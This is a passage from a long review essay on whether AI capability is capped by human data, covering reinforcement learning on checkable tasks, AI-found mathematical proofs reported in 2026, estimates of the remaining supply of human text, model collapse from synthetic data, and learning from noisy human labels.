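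One of the 20 was a later version of ProRL. At the length limit used in its training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing within that limit. This weakens the case for long training, although physics was not ProRL's main subject. Yang tested mathematics and physics, not code, and all the starting models had already learned to reason at length. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the familiar pattern in another model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

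The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from a task close to programming. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write specifications of what a program should do, in a form that a computer can check. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3 percent of the problems and the starting model solved 85.7 percent. The trained model did better with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was narrowing as the number of attempts approached 256, so the starting model might solve some of those 33 with more attempts, but it had not caught up.

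The general claim that this training cannot take a model beyond what it could already do has therefore *failed*, and Manufactoria is the clearest counterexample. But the claim has largely *held so far* for most of the released models that researchers have compared. The difference seems to depend on whether the training can give a useful signal on problems the model cannot yet solve, as partial credit did for Sun and colleagues.

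Greater reliability at each step can also make a large difference to whether a long program works. If a program needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the model gets each right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds on 12 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds on 82 percent. A starting model might need thousands of attempts to write a much longer program that the trained one usually gets right, and without a test nobody could pick out the attempt that worked. Even if the trained model is limited to what the starting model can occasionally write, it isn't necessarily limited to human ability, since a rare answer may combine ideas that no single programmer has put together. Most published comparisons use small open models, so they are weak evidence about how the systems that won the 2026 contests got so good.

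## Mathematics: whether a model trained on known proofs can find new ones

A proof checker verifies every step of a proof, whereas unit tests try a program on only some inputs, so mathematics should suit training on automatic checks even better than programming does. It is also the subject where a training-data ceiling sounds most obvious, since no training data contain the proof of an unproved theorem.

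Silver and Sutton use this example in their April 2025 essay, where they also claim that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence. They say the knowledge extracted from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit". They call progress from imitation alone "demonstrably slowing", though they give no figures. They expected AI to find new theorems by learning from its own attempts.

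Existing text contains the axioms and definitions from which many new theorems follow, so Silver and Sutton's point that it doesn't contain the theorems themselves is less decisive than it sounds. For physics, they imagine an AI trained on the human thinking of 300 years ago, which might have reasoned in Newton's terms and could only have got past them by testing its ideas against the world. A mathematical proof, by contrast, needs no experiment, and a proof checker shows only whether the reasoning is valid, without supplying new facts about the world.

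A broader claim is that language models can only rearrange what people have written, and so cannot do original mathematics however developers train them. Named people who predicted this are hard to find. The usual slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, but they were describing how language models string words together without reference to meaning, not predicting which theorems models could prove. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) used the slogan as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and many people on social media took the joke seriously and objected.

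### Whether predicting text has a human cap

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023), the host, Patel, suggested that a model trained to predict the next word might match people but not surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that predicting text well requires understanding the people and events that produced it. He said a model with that understanding could estimate what someone with far greater insight than any real person would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

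Twelve days later, the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes.

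If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* gives a medical counterpart to the example of Brahe's journal. The model has read a patient's report up to the word that describes the ammonia level, and it gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent. The usual training penalty is

−log p(the word that actually came next)

If the level was normal, the penalty is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If the model had learned enough medicine to give "normal" a 90 percent probability, the penalty would have been only 0.1. The doctor only copied down a laboratory result, so training keeps rewarding better predictions even after the model can predict such results better than the doctor could.

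The same reasoning applies to proofs, because a mathematician may spend years on a proof and publish only the steps that worked. The model has to predict the decisive step from the lines before it, and training would still reward it for improving even if it already predicted such steps better than any mathematician.

The training goal doesn't cap a model at human ability, but training may fall far short of that goal. Yudkowsky says, for example, that GPT models obviously won't manage to factor the products of large primes, even though the goal rewards it. A network may be too small to hold the necessary method, or there may be no series of small adjustments that leads to it. *If Anyone Builds It* also leaves open whether language models will become able to automate science.

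A model that predicted human mathematics perfectly would still, by default, write the proofs that people write, including the wrong ones. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a person's errors without being equally prone to them. His argument is therefore consistent with the averaging theorem, which limits how well a faithful copy performs, not how much it needs to know. Something else has to bring out the extra ability, such as further training or, as Sutskever suggested, asking the model for the work of an imaginary genius. One reader reviewing *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what pure prediction could achieve "academic in 2024", because developers were already adding synthetic data and other kinds of training.

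### From contest problems to open ones

DeepMind's AlphaProof is Silver and Sutton's main example of a program that went beyond human data. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. In July 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together with a second program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold. Some problems took it up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six. AlphaProof generated its own proofs, but it relied on about a million problems written by people, which DeepMind had used a language model to translate into Lean.

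In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contestants' time limit, and people graded the proofs. Both companies said they had used reinforcement learning.

FrontierMath is a set of much harder problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, with answers that a computer can check. The best models solved less than 2 percent at first and nearly all of them by September 2026. But the author of a FrontierMath or Olympiad problem already knows the answer. The claim about original mathematics is about theorems that nobody has proved, and AI produced important ones in 2026:

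| Date in 2026 | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| August | Ten results on problems stuck for at least a decade | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
| 8 September | A singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids | 10,000 OpenAI agents, directed by mathematicians |
| 6 October | The Unique Games Conjecture, among hundreds of other results | OpenAI |
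| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude |
| 23 November | Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| 2 December | Counterexample for the invariant subspace problem | An internal Claude research model |

### A geometry problem and a new code

The May result answers a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Among n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. When neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Bigger grids allow more, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n to the power 0.01. Erdős conjectured that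 this limit on growth holds for every arrangement, but OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed it.

The new idea came from a distant part of mathematics. The count in the grid depends on how numbers factor when the factors may include i, the square root of −1. For example, 65 becomes (2 + i)(2 − i)(3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), and the ways of combining these factors give the 16 neighbours. OpenAI explains that the proof starts from a familiar geometric idea and then uses algebraic number theory, which studies factorization in other extensions of the whole numbers. Abreu and colleagues set their small model similar but far easier questions, which joined two facts that no single expert knew together.

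Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and adds that human mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as writing that no earlier AI proof "has come close" to the standard of a top journal.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a kind of puzzle. A map shows towns joined by roads, and a solver must give each town one of k colours. Each road has a rule that pairs the colours at its ends. For example, red at one end may require green at the other, and blue may require red. If some colouring obeys every rule, the solver can find it easily by picking a colour for one town, following the roads to fill in the rest, and trying another colour if two rules conflict.

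If even 1 percent of the rules have to be broken, this method fails, because the solver can't tell which roads to ignore. Khot conjectured that this difficulty is unavoidable because, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell maps on which 99 percent of the rules can hold together from maps on which no colouring satisfies more than 1 percent. He conjectured the same for any other small percentage in place of 1. *NP-hard* means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If the conjecture is true, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard for many practical optimization problems, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*.

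Proofs of this type often replace the answer to a puzzle with a long coded string. A test then reads the string in a few places that differ by a little random noise, and checks that the entries agree. It is hard to find a code that makes strings encoding a real answer pass nearly always and strings encoding nothing usually fail. Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new code, built recursively and unlike the known "long code" and "short code". She called it "alien craziness", and thought that a proof with a more natural code might still exist.

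This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a language model can only repeat known techniques, but weaker evidence that the model can do everything a mathematician does. A Lean certificate establishes that the proof is correct, but Lean doesn't check whether anyone can follow it. Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied.

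### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a strip one unit wide, and Riemann suspected that they are all on its centre line. In August 2026 a research version of Claude failed to prove this, though according to Anthropic the attempt accidentally led to a different new result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Aaronson notes that by November AI had proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the line, an improvement on the limit of 1/2 set by the width of the strip.

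Few people expected a full proof that month. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. Like Lee Sedol's forecast in Go, these were estimates of how soon success would come, and there is no sign that they assumed training data would limit AI.

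Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers certified it the next day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists their checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the raw proof. People could certify the proof without understanding it, so the judge limit does not apply to whether it is correct.

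It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the AI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That may be true of this proof, but it doesn't show that models trained on known proofs can't find new ones. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

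It is also too early to say how original the proof is. According to Williams, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution probably requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that it connects a great many areas. People will have to work through the proof before it is clear whether it also contains a new type of mathematics.

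The invariant subspace problem seems to have involved less human steering. It concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place, and mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, must also send some smaller subspace into itself. Claude built an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Mathematicians already had examples in a broader class called Banach spaces, so Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The proof also passed three separate checkers.

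### What the companies have disclosed

Judging whether these systems only imitate known proofs requires knowing how they learned, but the companies have disclosed more about how they ran them. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing time. Quanta Magazine reports that for Navier–Stokes, the company used 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. Both are forms of search. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost of each of the ten August results at less than $2,000, but did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed to solve them.

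OpenAI published Lean versions of the ten proofs and a document in which the model reconstructs how it found them, but not the model's original reasoning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the training data for the models behind the 2026 results, or disclosed how much of the models' ability came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has been a standard part of training such models since 2024, so all of these models were very likely trained with it.

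The claim that language models cannot do original mathematics, however they are trained, has therefore turned out to be wrong. Models produced at least the unit distance and invariant subspace results without a mathematician steering each step.

Silver and Sutton's claim about imitation alone is harder to score. By the rule used for the other cases, it is *overtaken* in mathematics, since other methods have passed the limit and nobody has shown that imitation alone can. But this rating rests on little evidence about imitation alone. A fair test would give a model trained only to predict human text the same open problems and computing time as the other methods, then count its proofs. No company seems to have published such a test. It is also getting harder to run, because recent web text includes the output of models trained with reinforcement learning, and a model that copies that output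 is no longer imitating only people.

The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a model's coding ability also applies to mathematics. If it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, as Yue and colleagues argue, then the ability to find some of these proofs may have come from pretraining, and search and further training only made it usable. That would weaken Silver and Sutton's claim that such discoveries come from experience. Their claim is more plausible if the training adds new methods, as it did in the Manufactoria puzzles. The published results on open problems don't settle which explanation is right.

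Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for "anything you can definitely test" (post quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and code.

Within mathematics, P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The November proofs settled an algebraic version that complexity theorists had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. It concerns the *permanent*, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that looks like the determinant but has only plus signs. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix by additions and multiplications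 takes at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c. This grows faster than any power of n, which is what the conjecture required, but the best known method needs about 2ⁿ, which is vastly more.

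## The supply of human text

People who assert a supply limit, as Silver and Sutton do, mostly mean a limit on human text for language models. The claim can be examined with arithmetic because researchers have measured how much a model gains from more text.

They measure the gain with the model's *loss*, its average penalty on text it hasn't trained on. The penalty for each token (a word or a piece of one, on average about 0.8 English words) is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, as in the example of the ammonia report. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.03. A model that gave every token a probability of about 0.36 would have the same loss. Loss is also called *log-perplexity*.

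### What more text buys

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes, most of them on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite text. The published constants include E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

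Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. For that much text, the data term is 410.7 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.084. Doubling the text divides the term by 2^0.28, to about 0.069. The next doubling needs twice as much new text and reduces the term by less.

The formula also led developers to seek far more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of additional computing was to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, trained with the same amount of computing on four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. By the same reasoning, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens.

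The constants themselves turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made matters worse. The new fit has E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. It leaves a much smaller data term:

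| Constants | 15 trillion tokens | 30 trillion | 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 0.084 | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| 2022, before rounding | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| 2024 refit | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

The last column is roughly the amount of usable text that *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) later estimated was on the public web, counting repeated use. Under the refit, increasing the training text from Llama 3's amount to this one would lower the loss by only about 0.02. More text would therefore help less than DeepMind's constants implied, so running out of it would also matter less.

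That column is only a rough guide, since 400 trillion tokens is hundreds of times more than the models used to fit the formula were trained on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and tested it on larger ones, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing grew. The recommended balance between parameters and text has held up better, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

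### Why E is not a ceiling on ability

No amount of text or computing takes the loss below E, but E is a property of the text rather than a limit on AI capability. It is the average uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. For example, a novelist may call a character Anna or Maria for no reason that a reader could discover, so even a perfect predictor has to give each name some probability. A model that reached E would predict human writing as well as anything could, which, as Yudkowsky argued, may take more ability than producing the writing did.

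The floor also depends on the text. OpenAI's models have losses below 1 on the company's own code, well under the E of 1.69 for DeepMind's training text. This is consistent with the formula because code is more predictable than prose and the two companies split text into tokens differently.

Average loss is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts the tokens that matter. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token proof carries the decisive idea. If a model's probability for that token rises from 1 to 90 percent, its loss on the proof falls by log(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. On the published constants, doubling Llama 3's text would lower the loss by more than three times as much, perhaps without adding any such idea.

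Further training can make a model more capable without changing the base model's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### When the text was supposed to run out

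In the first version of their paper, in late 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In their 2024 revision, they predicted that if trends continued, a single training run would use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

The 2024 calculation goes roughly like this:

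1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that makes roughly 500 trillion tokens, though the true number could be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion.
2. Much of this is junk. Between 10 and 40 percent is good enough to train on.
3. Developers can use the same text several times, which makes it worth 3 to 5 times as much.
4. Using middling values, 500 trillion × 0.2 × 4 gives an effective stock of 400 trillion tokens.
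5. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth gives 330 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues averaged this growth trend with a second projection, based on how much computing power companies could afford. If developers make models cheaper to run by training smaller ones on more text than the formula gives, the date comes about a year earlier.

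Two findings led to a later forecast. In the first version, high-quality text meant mainly text that editors or experts select, such as books, news and scientific papers. Researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than such collections. They also found that repeating text during training harms models less than people had assumed.

Neither version predicts that AI will stop improving. The revised one concludes that developers will probably overcome the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. It describes hiring writers as less promising. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold more text than the indexed web, but using them would be a serious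 breach of privacy and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that a lack of data would stall AI at 10 percent.

News reports in November 2024 suggested that the shortage had begun earlier than predicted. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, partly because high-quality text was scarce. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

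That December Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He called data the fossil fuel of AI, since there is only one internet, and said that pretraining as people knew it would end. This is compatible with his 2023 argument against a human cap, which concerned the training goal, not the amount of text. He named likely successors to pretraining, including synthetic data and letting models compute for longer before they answer. The talk is hard to score as a forecast because he gave no date or level of ability.

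### Reading the same text again

Most early language models saw each document about once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained several hundred models to find out what repetition costs, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They estimated that U tokens of distinct text, read once and then R more times, are worth

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

tokens of fresh text. Four readings (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original, almost as good as new text. Sixteen readings are worth about 10.6 times, and no number of readings gets beyond 16.4. Reading Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens four times would therefore count as about 56 trillion, and would cut the data term from 0.084 to 0.058 on the published constants.

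Better selection also stretches the supply. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on every combination. Models trained on the 2025 text needed a twelfth of the computing to match the test scores of models trained on the 2019 text. The newer recipes reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that people had recommended on Reddit, while the 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by programs trained to identify pages that make models better.

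These models were tiny by current standards, as Patel and Han point out, and a tiny model can store only a small part of what it is trained on. A larger one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that the model has to be trained on it dozens of times, by which point further repetition stops helping. They add that if synthetic data helped only a little, the main source of pretraining progress would stall, because developers can only improve a fixed collection so far. They had no evidence that this was happening.

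### Training on the output of models

By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. At that rate, they would take about a year to match the amount of high-quality text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated was in the main public web archive. Whether such generated text is useful for training was disputed.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues predicted, in a 2023 preprint and in *Nature* in July 2024, that training models on model-generated text would do harm. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the cycle. The output got steadily worse, which they called *model collapse*. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

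When models train on the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. If an expression occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, a simple model that learns its frequency from a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, chance of never seeing it. A model that misses the expression never writes it, so no later model can learn it. After ten generations the expression has disappeared in about 84 percent of cases. A real network is less brittle because it can give some probability to things it has never seen, but it loses variety in much the same way.

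In that experiment each generation learned only from the one before. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original articles in the mix, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had already made this point in April 2024, in reply to the preprint. They argued that real developers keep the old internet text and add new text to it when they train a model.

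They worked out the difference for linear regression, the simplest case. If each generation's data replace the last, the errors add up, and after ten generations the error is ten times what it was after one. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is half of the total in the second generation, a third in the next, and so on. Its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of its share, so the total can never exceed

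1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error. Small language models behaved similarly, getting worse when the data were replaced but not when they accumulated.

The prediction of collapse therefore held for a closed loop, which no developer has a reason to build, but it has not come true for models trained on a mixture of human and synthetic text. Developers also chose what the models wrote and discarded much of it. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, took about 40 percent of its training tokens from synthetic data, much of it written by GPT-4o, yet it beat GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and contest mathematics. Microsoft had checked generated code by running it and dropped bad questions by comparing several answers to each, so Phi-4 learned from better material than GPT-4o would have produced unedited. Phi-4 was far worse than GPT-4o at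 recalling obscure facts, partly because it is a much smaller model. Rewriting what GPT-4o already knows also adds no new facts.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used synthetic text to avoid the drawbacks of repeating the same text in training. Before training Kimi K2 in 2025, it compared ways of training a model on a set of factual articles ten times. A model trained on the same wording ten times answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. One trained once on each of ten different rewordings answered 28.9 percent correctly. Rewording adds no new information, but the model seems to learn more from it than from repetition of the same sentences.

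### The loss since early 2026

For most of this time, outsiders couldn't check whether pretraining was still improving, because the leading companies kept their losses secret. Then OpenAI published its own. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using loss as a basis for shared safety limits, and accepted that publishing the figures would show competitors where the company stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

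In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the chart as confirmation of what he had been saying for a year.

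The factor of seven is less certain than it looks. The series has 13 models, few of them after the break, and METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, so a model trained on a larger share of code could improve on this sample without getting better at predicting anything else. OpenAI also concedes that the sample is small.

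Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports two further doubts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, there are fewer to predict and each is harder, so the loss per token goes up even if the model hasn't changed. That could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a drop in 2026 unless the company changed its tokens again.

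Anthropic followed on 4 December, when its chief science officer published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their numbers are not comparable.

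That flat stretch is evidence against equating the supply of text with the progress of AI. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5 (which the press had called Orion). Yet reasoning models arrived during this period, and Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability sped up at about the same time. In 2026, by contrast, there was a break in the loss, but neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a matching one. METR researchers suggest, as a hypothesis, that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of their own reasoning, which the loss does not measure.

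The cause of the 2026 drop is not public. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, gives the most deflationary explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining. gw argues that the company fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which incorporated two years of accumulated research at once, and that it then used computing power it previously couldn't. gw offers this as the default explanation without claiming to know that it is right. It fits the timing and Anthropic's steadier curve. If it is right, the flat years resulted from an engineering problem and are little evidence about a shortage of text, and the fast rate should not last.

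The claim that pretraining had ended by late 2024 has *failed*, at least at OpenAI, whose base models improved more in 2026 than in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The wider supply limit is harder to judge, because nobody outside the companies knows how much human text they have left. If the text had run out by 2024, as Sutskever's talk implied, the limit was *overtaken*, because reasoning models and reinforcement learning from automatic checks kept improving capability. If it had not, the limit has not yet been tested, and the window Villalobos and colleagues gave runs until 2032. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, but the number of tokens behind each point, and the share of them that people wrote, would do more to settle the question.

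## Human labels and ratings as a limit

Many useful tasks, such as writing a fair summary or giving sound advice, can't be checked automatically, so developers ask people to label examples or rate a model's answers, and then train on the results. People make mistakes, and one might expect a model trained on their labels to make the same ones.

### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues measured how many wrong training labels a network can tolerate in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. A network trained on this data still recognised 91 percent of new digits. Another network, trained on small photographs in ten categories, reached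 85 percent accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

The network could do this because the wrong labels were spread evenly. Among 101 labels for images of a seven, about 11 say "7" and about 10 say each of the other digits. Each training step follows the average of many examples, so the pushes towards different wrong digits roughly cancel, leaving a small push towards the right one. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that with K categories, unlimited data and evenly spread errors, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten digits the threshold is 90 percent, and about 89 percent of the labels in the MNIST experiment were wrong.

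Noisy labels raise the amount of data a network needs. The MNIST network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, trained ordinary networks on smaller, tabular data sets after corrupting 40 percent of the labels. The networks gradually memorised the wrong labels, and those that memorised more did worse on new examples.

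Errors that many labellers share are a different problem. Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one, and then it collapsed. If most people who see a certain scrawled seven call it a one, more labels only increase the probability the network assigns to the wrong digit.

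With numerical ratings, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose all raters share an error b, and each adds an independent error of typical size s. The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

If b is 3 and s is 10, the expected squared error is 109 for one rater, 10 for the average of 100 raters, and 9.01 for the average of 10,000. The error stays above 9 however many raters are averaged.

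### Students that outdo their teachers

A student can sometimes avoid even its teacher's systematic errors, if it knows something about the task already. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because they expected people to have to supervise models better than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the person:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
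2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 70, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers scores 80, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy.

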